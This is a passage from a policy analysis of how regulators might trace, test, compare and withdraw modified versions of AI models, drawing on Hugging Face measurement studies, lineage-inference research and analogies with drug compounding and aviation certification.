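These policies have not kept out harmful image tools. The watchdog AI Forensics found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Only 3% of tools, presumably from a larger set, had any moderation. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) adds that the fake images included minors, and that users didn't have to bypass security to make them. The findings prompted scrutiny from EU and UK regulators.

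When one site enforces a ban, users may move the models to another. Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. Its users organized on the chat service Discord to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found them. A law that applied to every large site would make such moves harder, and a site that followed the rules wouldn't lose users to a more permissive competitor.

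Legal duties are hardest to defend when they require a hosting site to check every upload. A site with well over a million models can't test them all, and many descriptions don't reveal what a modification did. If a site faces fines for missing a dangerous model but no penalty for removing a harmless one, it will remove too many harmless models. Small sites might close, and some files would move to sites that ignore the law.

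Removal can also become political. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reports on research by Michael Veale of University College London and Robert Gorwa of the WZB Berlin Social Science Center into how AI platforms moderate models. A government with broad power to order removals could easily use it against models that mock its leaders.

A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. Rules could require large sites to act when a regulator identifies a particular dangerous version, give the uploader a reason and allow an appeal. They could also require sites to ask uploaders whether they knowingly changed the safeguards of a regulated model and, if so, to ask for a registration number. Some people would lie, but a site could check the answer without testing the model, and a false answer would give the site a simple reason to remove the file.

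## Tracing, testing and withdrawing modified versions

An overseer can't enforce any of these duties without knowing which versions exist and which vetted model each came from. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports 2,942,466 public models on the site. Uploaders created 1,145,805 of them in 2025, more than 3,000 a day.

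### What uploaders declare

A model's *lineage* is the record of which model it was made from, back to the first. The easiest evidence of lineage to get is what the uploader chose to declare. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6% of 1.92 million Hugging Face models had a tag naming a base model. The other 70% include models trained from scratch, which have no base model to declare, so nobody knows how many tags are missing.

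Model cards help less than one would hope. Laufer and colleagues found that the median card has only about 238 words. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, looked at over 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no card or a card with no useful information about the model's origins. After reading 500 cards by hand, they estimated that fewer than half of the remaining models had a card naming the actual parent. The others often named just the first model in the family. That leaves at most a fifth of all models with a card that identifies the parent. (*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) puts the share with no card at all above 60%. That doesn't fit Laufer's later count of about a third, and may be the 2024 figure with the uninformative cards counted as missing.)

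Popular models are also poorly documented. Erfan and colleagues used a tool to gather the documentation for each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads into an *AI bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of what a model is and what went into it. The part covering matters such as training data, limitations and safety risks was 19.5% complete on average. Only 39% of the models had documentation that named a dataset. The tool probably misses some information that uploaders wrote in ordinary prose, since it left two fields empty for every model.

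Most people who try to trace a model's lineage by hand fail. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports a survey in which 27.9% of model publishers and 31.4% of model users had been able to trace the lineage of a model they wanted to reuse. Publishers most often complained that modified models aren't clearly linked to their originals.

Software can fill in some missing metadata. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for license and method of modification were empty. But a model normally comes with a configuration file that programs need to load it, and modifying the model changes the settings in that file. For example, a quantized version gains settings for quantization, and many derivatives lose general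 settings for text generation. The researchers trained classifiers to guess the missing entries from the names of these settings and the model's tags. They could then trace the modification methods used in 131,788 family chains, up from 31,795.

However, the links in those chains came from the parents Hugging Face already listed. The method can suggest that a model is a merge, but it won't find a parent the uploader left out.

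### Inferring parentage from the weights

When a developer hasn't declared a model's parent, an overseer has to examine the models themselves. The easier task is to tell whether two models are related at all. A test by Nikolic and others checks whether two models' next-word predictions are more alike than those of unrelated models, so it needs only their outputs. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried this test on 176 language models in *Witness Overlap*. It recognized 146 of 160 true descendants and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

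That result is excellent for checking a suspected model, but less so for searching the whole site. At one false match in 2,400, comparing one vetted model with 2.9 million others would produce about 1,200 false matches. The rate is also very uncertain because it is based on one error. An overseer would do better to narrow the search first, for instance to models of the same size and design.

The test also can't tell which of two related models came first. Li and colleagues' method determines the order by using a third model from the same family, which they call a witness.

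A model's weights can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Fine-tuning moves the model from its parent's point, P, to a new point, A. Someone else's fine-tuning moves another copy from P to W, the witness. Because the space has so many dimensions, two different training runs usually move the weights in nearly unrelated directions, so the angle at P between the directions to A and W is close to 90 degrees. The angle at A between the directions to P and W is much smaller, because both lead back toward the parent. If the two moves are the same length and exactly perpendicular, the angle at A is 45 degrees.

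The test measures closeness with the cosine of the angle, which is 0 for a right angle and 1 for identical directions. It computes the cosine at each of the two candidates and picks the one with the lower value as the parent. If ρ is the cosine between the two moves and λ is the length of A's move divided by the length of W's, the values are

at the parent: ρ

at the child: (λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

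The test correctly identifies the parent whenever ρ is less than λ/2, because the child's value is then higher than the parent's. In the experiments, the values averaged 0.02 at the parent and 0.55 at the child. The test goes wrong when the child changed much less than the witness did, or when the two training runs pushed in similar directions. For example, with λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.06, the child's value is 0.04, which is lower than the parent's, so the test wrongly identifies the child as the parent.

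With one witness, the method got the direction right in 95.3% of cases, and averaging over every available witness raised this to 99.4%. The whole evaluation took about eight hours on one graphics processor. Rounding the weights to eight bits did little harm. The method was worse at distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. When two models from the same family are merged, the method can usually show that the result descends from the family's root, but it can't identify which two models were merged. Li and colleagues make no claim about merges across families.

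An overseer needs the weights of all three models, in a matching layout, to use this method. The researchers checked its results against the lineage that uploaders had declared, and didn't test it on models whose origin someone had tried to disguise. The method should work well on models from careless uploaders, who are probably the majority.

### Inferring parentage from behavior

When a company offers a modified model only through an online service, the overseer needs the company's cooperation to get the weights. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, infer a model's lineage from the probabilities it assigns to text the overseer supplies. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of that task's examples, and later versions inherit much of the increase.

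Suppose a developer fine-tuned a base model on math problems, and someone then fine-tuned the math model on translation. The overseer has all three and wants to know the translation model's parent. For each candidate, the method, called TRACE-Edge, measures how much better the translation model fits each task than the candidate does. It then computes

score = largest gain − the larger of (second-largest gain, size of the biggest loss).

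A true parent should differ from its child by a single task. Suppose the translation model gains 0.5 on translation and nothing on math compared with the math model, for a score of 0.5. Compared with the base model, it gains 0.6 on math and 0.5 on translation, for a score of only 0.1. The method therefore picks the math model as the parent. For a larger family, it scores every pair in both directions and chooses the tree with the highest total.

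The researchers tested TRACE-Edge on 25 families they built, each with seven or nine models. It identified the right parent for 74% of models when it used the training examples, and for 56% when it used similar examples from outside the training data. A random guess would be right 12% to 17% of the time. In the families built from an eight-billion-weight Llama model, accuracy without the training examples fell to 23%, worse than assuming that every model came straight from the root.

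An overseer will seldom have a modifier's training data, so 56% is the more relevant figure. Even that figure applies only when the overseer knows the root and every task involved, and when there are no merged models or missing generations. This is enough to justify further investigation but not an accusation. When the researchers compared the weights instead, linking the closest models identified every parent-child pair, though not which model was the parent. A regulator with a serious suspicion should therefore ask for the weight files.

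Some modifiers will dispute the answer. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, describe a procedure for an authority that has both models' weights and some records from the parent's owner, including the parent's weights before training. The authority uses the difference between parent and child to construct a third model. If the child came from the parent, the parent's knowledge that the child lost should show up in this third model. The procedure is also meant to catch people who falsely claim to have made somebody else's parent model. For safety oversight, it would be more worrying if a modifier falsely named a well-tested parent to benefit from its good record.

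### Choosing which versions to test

Suppose the overseer has found 100,000 versions, of which 1%, or 1,000, would fail a safety test. If it tests 300 chosen at random, the chance that they all pass is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.049, so it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. But it will find only about three of the 1,000 failing versions. To find half of them, it would have to test about 50,000 versions.

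A random sample can therefore show roughly how common failures are, but it is a poor way to catch them. If all 300 versions pass, the overseer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but almost 1,000 versions could still be bad. Rarer failures need larger samples. If only 0.1% of versions fail, 300 tests have a 26% chance of finding at least one failure, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000 tests.

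To catch more failures with the same number of tests, the overseer has to look where failures are more likely or would matter more. Download counts are one guide. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of Hugging Face downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, and 851,000 models accounted for 97.6%. A few thousand tests could therefore cover a large share of ordinary use. Some accounts that repackage other people's models are also very popular. One of them, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of the downloads of models created in the last year of the data, so checking how it compresses its models would cover many users.

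Download counts are an imperfect measure of a model's use or risk. Longpre and colleagues found that automatic software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses, so in some analyses they counted only downloads from a model's first year. A criminal also needs only one copy, so a version with 12 downloads could still be dangerous.

Sampling by capability makes more sense for the worst harms. The overseer would start with vetted models that their developers found to be close to a dangerous ability, then test their descendants, which is one reason accurate lineage records matter. Model size is a rough substitute when nobody has published such results. Uploaders often don't state it, but Longpre and colleagues estimated it from file sizes, raising the share of models with a known or estimated size from 23.6% to 98%. However, large models cost more to test, and sampling by capability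 would miss the weak image models that people adapt to make abuse material.

The easiest way to choose which versions to test is by their declared purpose. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 versions are advertised as uncensored, and these include 600 of the 1,000 that would fail. Testing 300 of them would find about 18 failures, compared with about three if the 300 were drawn at random from all versions. This only works when modifiers describe their models honestly and know how their changes affected safety. In Han and Takahashi's audit, an ordinary coding model lost more safety than one whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals.

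If a regulator can run 1,000 tests, it seems sensible to use about 300 on a random sample of versions and the rest on capable or suspicious ones. The random tests would show whether the regulator is targeting the right versions. None of these approaches covers versions that modifiers keep private.

### Comparing a version with its original

A modified version's score means little without the original's score on the same test. Williams and colleagues draw a comparison with generic drugs, whose makers must show that their product is equivalent to the brand-name one. They suggest that a modifier could similarly show that its version meets the same safety benchmarks as the original. Because two test results are rarely identical, equivalence would need a numerical limit on how far the scores can differ.

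Suppose the original complies with 10 of 500 harmful requests (2%) and the modified version with 20 of 500 (4%). The regulator will tolerate an increase of up to 3 points. The observed increase is 2 points, which looks acceptable, but the standard error is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 500 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 500) ≈ 0.0108,

or 1.08 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −0.1 to 4.1 points. The interval includes zero, so the test hasn't shown that the version is worse. But it also includes 4 points, so the test hasn't shown that the increase is within the tolerance.

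The outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A small test benefits the modifier if the regulator must prove that a version is worse. With 50 requests and the same percentages, the interval would run from roughly −5 to 9 points, and hardly any version would fail. Requiring the modifier to show that the increase is below 3 points is clearly better for safety. A small test then counts against the modifier, who has a reason to pay for a larger one. At the same percentages, bringing the upper end of the interval down to 3 points would take about 2,230 requests per model, but a version that really was no worse than the original would usually pass with 500.

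The calculation above treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. If both models get the same 500 requests, the overseer can compare their answers request by request. Suppose the modified version complied with the same 10 requests as the original, plus 10 more. The interval then narrows to about 0.8 to 3.2 points. This shows that the modified version is worse than the original, and it still hasn't met the tolerance.

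The regulator also has to choose a tolerance that suits the type of request. If the original complies with 2% of requests, a tolerance of three percentage points would allow a modified version that complies with 5%, two and a half times as often. That might be acceptable for rude jokes but far too much for help with nerve agents.

A mistake about a modified model's lineage can ruin the comparison with its original. On harmful requests, Han and Takahashi scored both Meta's raw Llama-3.2-1B and Aegis-SFT-DPO below the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, the first by 17.5 points and the second by 14.2. If the card for Aegis-SFT-DPO had listed the raw model as its parent, Aegis-SFT-DPO would have appeared 3.3 points safer than its original.

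### Changes that need no new review

Even with good tests, an overseer can't review every change to every model. Regulators of medical devices, medicines and aircraft have the same problem and have dealt with it in different ways.

Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of an AI medical device can submit a plan for future changes, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The plan describes the expected changes, how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they could have. If the FDA agrees to the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission for each. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the guidance also explains when a change does need a new submission.

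For approved medicines, the rules in eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* grade changes by their potential to harm the drug's quality, and so its safety or effectiveness:

- If the potential is substantial, as with most changes to the formula or anything that might affect sterility, the maker needs approval before selling the changed drug.
- If it is moderate, the maker notifies the FDA and may start selling after 30 days unless the FDA objects.
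- If it is minimal, as when the maker removes an ingredient that affects only the color, the maker describes the change in its next annual report.

The maker must assess the effects of a manufacturing change of any grade before distributing the drug. It can also submit a testing protocol for a type of change, and if the FDA approves the protocol, later changes of that type may move to a less demanding grade.

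Both schemes apply to a company that changes its own product. Aviation's supplemental type certificates are closer to the AI case because outsiders who make a major change to someone else's certified design also need one, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). Getting one takes data, engineering analysis and often ground or flight tests, according to *Let's Talk STC* by AOPA, a pilots' association. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains in *Supplemental Type Certificates* that the new certificate incorporates the original by reference.

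The FAA's *Field Approvals and Supplemental Type Certificates* also describes two lighter certificates, one for a single aircraft, identified by its serial number, and a "no-hazard" one for convenience features that the safety standards don't require. A hospital that runs a fine-tuned model only on its own servers resembles the owner of that single aircraft. It could reasonably face a narrower review than a company that distributes the same version to everyone, as long as it needed a new approval before sharing the model.

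| Precedent | What it would ask of a modifier |
|---|---|
| Change control plan | Keep to the kinds of change that the original developer planned for, run the developer's tests, and keep the results |
| Graded changes | Assess every change, then get approval, give 30 days' notice or report once a year, depending on the risk |
| Supplemental certificate | For a major change, test the whole modified version and show that it still meets the standard the original met |

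A change control plan looks like the best fit for routine fine-tuning. The original developer does the difficult thinking once and gives small modifiers a list of tests and a pass mark. However, developers would have to write plans for other people's changes, and may not want the responsibility. The plan should also require checks on the finished model as well as the training data, since harmless-looking data can have harmful effects.

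Graded notices would be harder to run. If just 1% of the models uploaded to Hugging Face in 2025 had required 30 days' notice, the regulator would have received more than 30 notices a day. Supplemental certificates would be slower still, and make sense only for major changes to the most capable models.

All of these arrangements apply to products that a regulator has already approved against a known standard. Most AI models have no such approval, and the American government's tests are voluntary and classified. Skipping a new review is only reassuring if the first review was good and whoever modifies the model can find out what it covered.

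### Withdrawing a version

If a version fails and its maker can't fix it, the overseer will want it withdrawn. A developer can switch off a version that runs only on its own service, although a competitor may already have trained another model on its outputs.

Removing a model's public listing may not stop it from circulating. In June 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a version of the open-weight model GPT-J that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had fine-tuned on posts from a notoriously offensive message board. People who had already downloaded the file kept it, and copies remained available by torrent and from the Internet Archive.

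The same thing can happen when a developer withdraws its own model. The AI company Runway released the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022 and deleted it from its Hugging Face page in August 2024. In Longpre and colleagues' data for the following year, a model called "stable-diffusion-v1-5" had 2.4% of downloads of models created that year, and another, labeled an archive, had 1.1%. Runway's own upload was two years old by then, so others must have posted these copies.

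Neither case shows that removals are useless, since nobody knows how many people would have downloaded the models if the listings had stayed up. A removal also cuts off software that fetches a model from the site each time it runs, unless the user has saved a copy. A determined user will probably still find a removed model, but a casual user may well choose another one.

A site could make withdrawn files harder to re-upload by keeping a *hash* of each one, a short code computed from its contents, and blocking any upload with the same hash. This stops only exact copies, because changing a single weight changes the hash. To catch altered copies, the site could use the lineage tests, which still work after someone has compressed the model or added a little random noise to its weights. A person would need to check the matches, because the tests could also flag a harmless model related to the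 withdrawn version.

Finding the people who already have the file may do more good than removing the listing. The recall of the New England Compounding Center's steroid recovered only about a tenth of it, but officials could use the firm's shipping records to identify which clinics to contact. EU food law requires every business to be able to identify its suppliers and the businesses it supplied, and Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers could similarly be required to record which model they started from and how they changed it. A hosting site could reach recipients by notifying the accounts that downloaded a withdrawn version, though this would miss people who downloaded the file without an account or got it from somebody else. But a hospital or a software company would generally want to know that its model had failed a safety test, and would have its own reasons to stop using it.

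The notice should also go to anyone who built on the withdrawn version. Models derived from it may have the same fault, and they stay online under other names after the site removes it. The overseer has to test each of these models, or ask their makers to, starting with those with the most users and derived models of their own.

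## Applying the compounding approach to four modified models

Compounding law lets people customize a product without a full approval for every version, which is roughly what an overseer of modified AI models wants too. How much of it the overseer can borrow depends on whether five premises, all at least partly true of drugs, are also true of models:

1. The approval of an original doesn't show that a changed version is safe.
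2. Some changed versions meet real needs.
3. The risk grows with the number of people supplied.
4. Regulators can identify and inspect large suppliers.
5. Suppliers can withdraw a bad product.

### Testing the premises

A regulator that has approved an original drug or AI model still knows too little about a changed version. A drug approval doesn't even cover an identical product from another company, because each new batch could be contaminated or have the wrong strength. A copied model file, by contrast, behaves like the original if people run it with the same settings and filters. One good test therefore covers every copy, while a drug maker has to test each batch. If testing a version costs $20,000 and the version has 5,000 customers, the test costs $4 per customer.

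Modified models also meet real needs, such as a hospital's need for a model that understands its clinical notes. But AI has no equivalent of the prescriber. A doctor who orders a compounded drug is supposed to have considered the patient, and holds a license the state can revoke. Nobody in a similar position confirms that a customer needs a model without refusals.

Whether risk grows with the number of people supplied depends on how the harm happens. Suppose a medical chatbot gives advice that injures one user in 10,000. It will injure about 10 people among 100,000 users and 100 among a million, much as a contaminated drug does more damage when more patients receive it. Deliberate misuse works differently, since one capable person may be enough for a disaster. If each recipient independently has a probability q of being such a person, the chance of at least one among N recipients is

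1 − (1 − q)^N.

With q at one in a million, the chance is about 0.1% for 1,000 recipients, 63% for a million and over 99.99% for ten million. So the risk grows with the number of recipients but eventually levels off. The recipients also aren't a random sample. A version advertised as uncensored will attract more of the people an overseer worries about. If q were one in a thousand, the chance would reach 63% with only 1,000 downloads.

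Large drug suppliers are easier to find than large suppliers of models. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that insurers help the FDA here, because patients who want insurance to pay need a recognized provider and a listed product. Insurance often doesn't cover weight-loss drugs, though, so this check probably did little to restrain sellers of copies. A company that sells a modified model can at least be traced through its customers and bank account, but an anonymous uploader can supply a million people without having either. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that cloud companies could spot unreported frontier training by the enormous computing power it uses, but that wouldn't expose someone who fine-tunes a model for an hour on a rented machine.

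Withdrawal works better for models than for drugs if the supplier runs the model itself, because the supplier can switch off a bad version for every customer on the same day. It works worse than for drugs once the supplier has published the weights.

The comparison therefore works quite well for a company that sells access to a model it runs. It works badly for an anonymous upload because an overseer may be unable to find the supplier or recover the product, and the number of downloads is a poor measure of the danger.

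### How models differ from medicines

Compounders often start from a bulk ingredient rather than the approved product, so the FDA's review of Wegovy doesn't establish the purity of semaglutide powder from another factory. Modifiers usually start from the vetted model itself, so its developer's findings about its dangerous abilities are still useful. A regulator can ask a modifier to compare the new version with its parent, which takes less work than testing it from scratch. Distillation is the closest AI equivalent to working from bulk ingredients, because the resulting model can imitate a vetted model without containing any of it.

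The cost of making copies also matters. The New England Compounding Center had to fill each of the 17,675 vials it shipped. A firm working on that scale needs equipment, staff and income, so a regulator has things it can inspect or take away. Once someone has modified a model, further copies cost almost nothing, and the modifier may neither know nor control how many people have one. An overseer therefore has to ask whether the modifier let others get the weights, because the modifier's own output doesn't measure the supply.

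Drug rules mainly protect the patient, who wants a clean and correctly measured product, so buyers can help enforce them, as hospitals did when they moved their business to registered outsourcing facilities. But someone who wants help writing malware will look for the model version that fails a safety test. Labels don't help much either, because the person using a model can read a warning but the stranger whose computer that person attacks can't. A patient may reasonably accept extra risk for a lower price, but nobody can accept it on a stranger's behalf. Customer pressure should still work for products such as a clinic's chatbot, where bad advice hurts the clinic's own patients.

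### Why approval fits AI poorly

Carpenter and Ezell ask whether governments should license the most capable AI models the way the FDA licenses drugs. They define *approval regulation* as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it.

Such a system needs a clearly defined product, which in drug law is a particular molecule. With AI, it is hard to say when a modified model becomes a new product that needs its own approval. A newly trained model may also be so similar to an existing one that treating it as new makes little sense.

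The definition also matters after release. The FDA can pool reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. If a modified chatbot gives dangerous advice, the fault may be specific to that version or shared by every model made from the same original. A regulator that can't tell which versions are comparable could collect many reports and learn little from them. In one of Carpenter and Ezell's scenarios, a regulator makes an informed decision about the original model and never sees the modified one.

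For modified models this looks like the most serious difficulty, but Carpenter and Ezell rank two others higher for frontier AI as a whole. One is enforcement, which is imperfect even for drugs. They cite research on drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years later. The other, perhaps the most important, is that AI has no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, for example, and can count cases in large samples, whereas AI evaluators are trying to estimate the chance of events that have never happened.

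Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval. They think governments could learn from lighter rules first, such as registration and incident reports, while researchers improve the tests. American drug law developed this way, and the FDA learned over time to accept stand-ins for the most important outcomes, such as tumor shrinkage for longer life. A model's refusal rate is a similar stand-in for harm, though nobody has shown how closely the two are related. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that if governments learn gradually, the worst harm could come early and be hard to undo.

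The parts they would try first look similar to the rules for outsourcing facilities. One incentive they describe may also apply to modified models. A drug company has a reason to behave well with the FDA because it will want approval for its next drug. A company that expects to register many modified models would have some of the same motive, but someone using an anonymous account can start again under a new name.

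### A two-tier rule

The rule sketched here was devised for this comparison and is based on the American distinction between pharmacies and outsourcing facilities. It sorts modifiers by how widely they supply a modified version of a vetted model. Toh and Jain have published a scheme with three tiers and registration, but theirs sorts people by what they may use. Anyone could use a weak model for learning, stronger research models could require registration, and only vetted organizations could use the most capable ones.

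| | Local use | Wide supply |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in this tier | A modifier that keeps the weights to itself and serves its own staff or fewer than 1,000 outside users | A modifier that passes on the weights or serves at least 1,000 outside users |
| Before use | Record the parent and the change, and run a short published test on both versions | Register, then submit a fuller test showing that the new version isn't materially less safe than its parent |
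| Afterwards | Keep the records for an inspector | Report serious incidents within 15 days, and notify customers if the version has to be withdrawn |

The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary, and a company couldn't stay below it by dividing its customers among affiliates. Outsourcing facilities can start selling before anyone has inspected them, but a modified model couldn't be sold until the test results were in. The public register would list registered modifiers separately from versions that had passed.

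### Four cases

Suppose three modifiers start from the same open-weight model, which took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Its developer found that the model could give serious help with a biological weapon if its refusals failed.

- A hospital fine-tunes the model with 10^20 operations so that its staff can summarize patient records.
- A software company fine-tunes it with 10^21 operations to answer patients' questions, then sells access to 5,000 clinics. The company doesn't notice that the training weakened the model's refusals.
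- An anonymous account trains out the refusals with 100 examples and publishes the weights for free.

In the fourth case, another developer has kept an equally large model private and now lets customers fine-tune it through its service for the first time.

A sensible rule would require little of the hospital but require the company to test its product and report harm. It would also aim to keep the stripped model from spreading, and require the developer to consider the risks of fine-tuning before opening the service. The table compares the four rules with that standard. It treats the FRONTIER Act as if Congress had passed it, and assumes that the government applying the test from Williams and colleagues already regulates both models.

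| Case | EU one-third rule | FRONTIER Act bill | Williams and colleagues' test | Two-tier sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | No duties | Probably no duties | No duties, unless it learns that it weakened the safeguards | Light duties |
| Company | No duties | Probably no duties | Probably no duties, for the same reason | Full duties |
| Anonymous upload | No duties | Probably no duties | Full duties, but hard to enforce | Full duties, but hard to enforce |
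| Developer opening fine-tuning | Already has a provider's duties | A new public report, if the change calls for a risk assessment | Outside the test | No duties when it opens the service |

### The hospital

The EU rule does not cover the hospital because its fine-tuning used only a millionth of the threshold, which is 10^26 operations for this model. Keeping the model in-house would not have been enough to exempt it, because under the European Commission's guidelines, internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. The hospital therefore has no duty under this rule to check whether fine-tuning damaged the safeguards. This gap is fairly small because only hospital staff use the model, though a bad summary could still hurt a patient.

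The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would burden the hospital only if a court treated everyone who fine-tunes a frontier model as a frontier developer. Even then, the hospital wouldn't have to publish a report, because it isn't making the model available to a third party. But it would have to report any unauthorized access to the model's weights within 72 hours. Anyone can already download nearly the same weights, so reporting the access would usually be pointless.

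Williams and colleagues' test would burden only a hospital careful enough to check its version and find the weaker refusals. That hospital could probably show the risk was acceptable by pointing out that only staff can use the model.

The sketch avoids this problem by requiring the short test of everyone. It repeats a weakness of pharmacy regulation, though, because a local user doesn't have to report incidents. If the same kind of fine-tuning caused errors at 50 hospitals, the regulator might not see the pattern.

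### The company selling to thousands of clinics

Three of the four rules probably don't cover the company. Under the EU rule, the number of clinics doesn't matter, and the company used only a hundred-thousandth of the threshold amount of computing power. The Commission calls its criterion primarily forward-looking and expects it to cover more modifiers as they use more computing power, but that won't help with damage that takes almost no computing power to cause.

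The EU's separate rules for high-risk systems could apply to the company from December 2027 if clinics used its product for a listed purpose, such as emergency triage. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes draft guidance under which a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses. This could burden a company that forgot to write the exclusion. A company that knows its customers use the product for high-risk purposes could also try to avoid the rules just by adding one.

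The FRONTIER Act doesn't cover the company because, on the more plausible reading, someone else trained the frontier model. Williams and colleagues' test doesn't cover it because the company doesn't know that it weakened the safeguards. Their backstop for heavy use of computing power wouldn't apply either, because they suggest starting it at 10% of the threshold that defines a regulated model. Under the American threshold, that would be 10^25 operations, or 10,000 times what the company used.

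The sketch covers the company, and the required test has a fair chance of revealing the weaker refusals. But the sketch would impose the same duties on a company that had changed only the chatbot's tone. A company with thousands of customers can spread the cost among them, so the burden is tolerable if the test is quick and the regulator doesn't take months to read the results.

A state that wanted to adopt the sketch would have to consider the FRONTIER Act's limits on new state duties for AI developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the bill would preserve state rules on those who deploy or use AI. A state could probably still regulate how clinics use the chatbot, but it might not be able to require the company to test whether the chatbot helps with biological weapons.

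### The anonymous upload

The uploader used far too little computing power to become a provider under the EU rule. The AI Act also defines making a model available on the market as supplying it, even for free, "in the course of a commercial activity", so a hobbyist who gained nothing from the upload might have no duties even after a much larger modification. The EU's new ban on tools for making sexual images doesn't cover a text model that helps with weapons.

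The FRONTIER Act could make a federal response harder. According to the summary from Trahan's office, a federal body could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency orders to frontier developers. If the uploader isn't a frontier developer, the government could issue an order against the original developer, who no longer controls the file. Agencies might still have other legal grounds for acting, but it would be odd for a safety law to exclude imminent catastrophic risk.

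The sketch and Williams and colleagues' test both apply to the upload, which is an improvement in principle. But the regulator can't fine anyone unless it can identify the account holder, so it would depend on the hosting site to refuse or remove the file.

The sketch also creates its worst unnecessary burden here, because it puts anyone who passes on weights in the upper tier. A hobbyist who shares a compressed model for laptops would have the same duties as the company with 5,000 clinics. Most hobbyists would ignore the rule or stop sharing. A better rule would require only a short registration form from them, and the fuller test once a version had many downloads or if the modifier had knowingly changed the safeguards. This change borrows a question from Williams and colleagues, and the uploader in this example would still have the full duties from the start.

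### The developer opening fine-tuning access

The EU already treats this developer as the provider of a model with systemic risk, and the Commission expects such providers to assess and reduce that risk continuously. The developer may also count as the modifier when customers fine-tune the model. This covers the case fairly well, although the one-third rule doesn't require a separate review on the day the service opens.

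The FRONTIER Act suits this case best because the developer may have to publish a report by the time the service opens. Customers might then create thousands of versions without any of them requiring another report. If the Commerce Department's criteria were too broad, the developer might also have to write a report for a trivial option, such as letting customers adjust the model's tone.

Williams and colleagues' test applies only to people who modify someone else's model, so it intentionally excludes the developer. They would give original developers separate duties, such as blocking fine-tuning that uses more than about 10% of the original training compute, or running extra checks before allowing it. For this model, the limit would be 3 × 10^25 operations, 300,000 times what the hospital used. That limit wouldn't stop a customer from training out the refusals.

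The sketch does not cover the launch of the service because nobody has modified a model yet. It may also fail to account for the total number of users later. If 2,000 customers each create a version for 200 outside users, every customer stays in the lower tier, although the developer is running modified models for 400,000 people. The sketch could count all of those users as the developer's own. The developer would then have to register, test customers' versions and report incidents. It can do this more easily than its customers can because it runs every version on its own computers.
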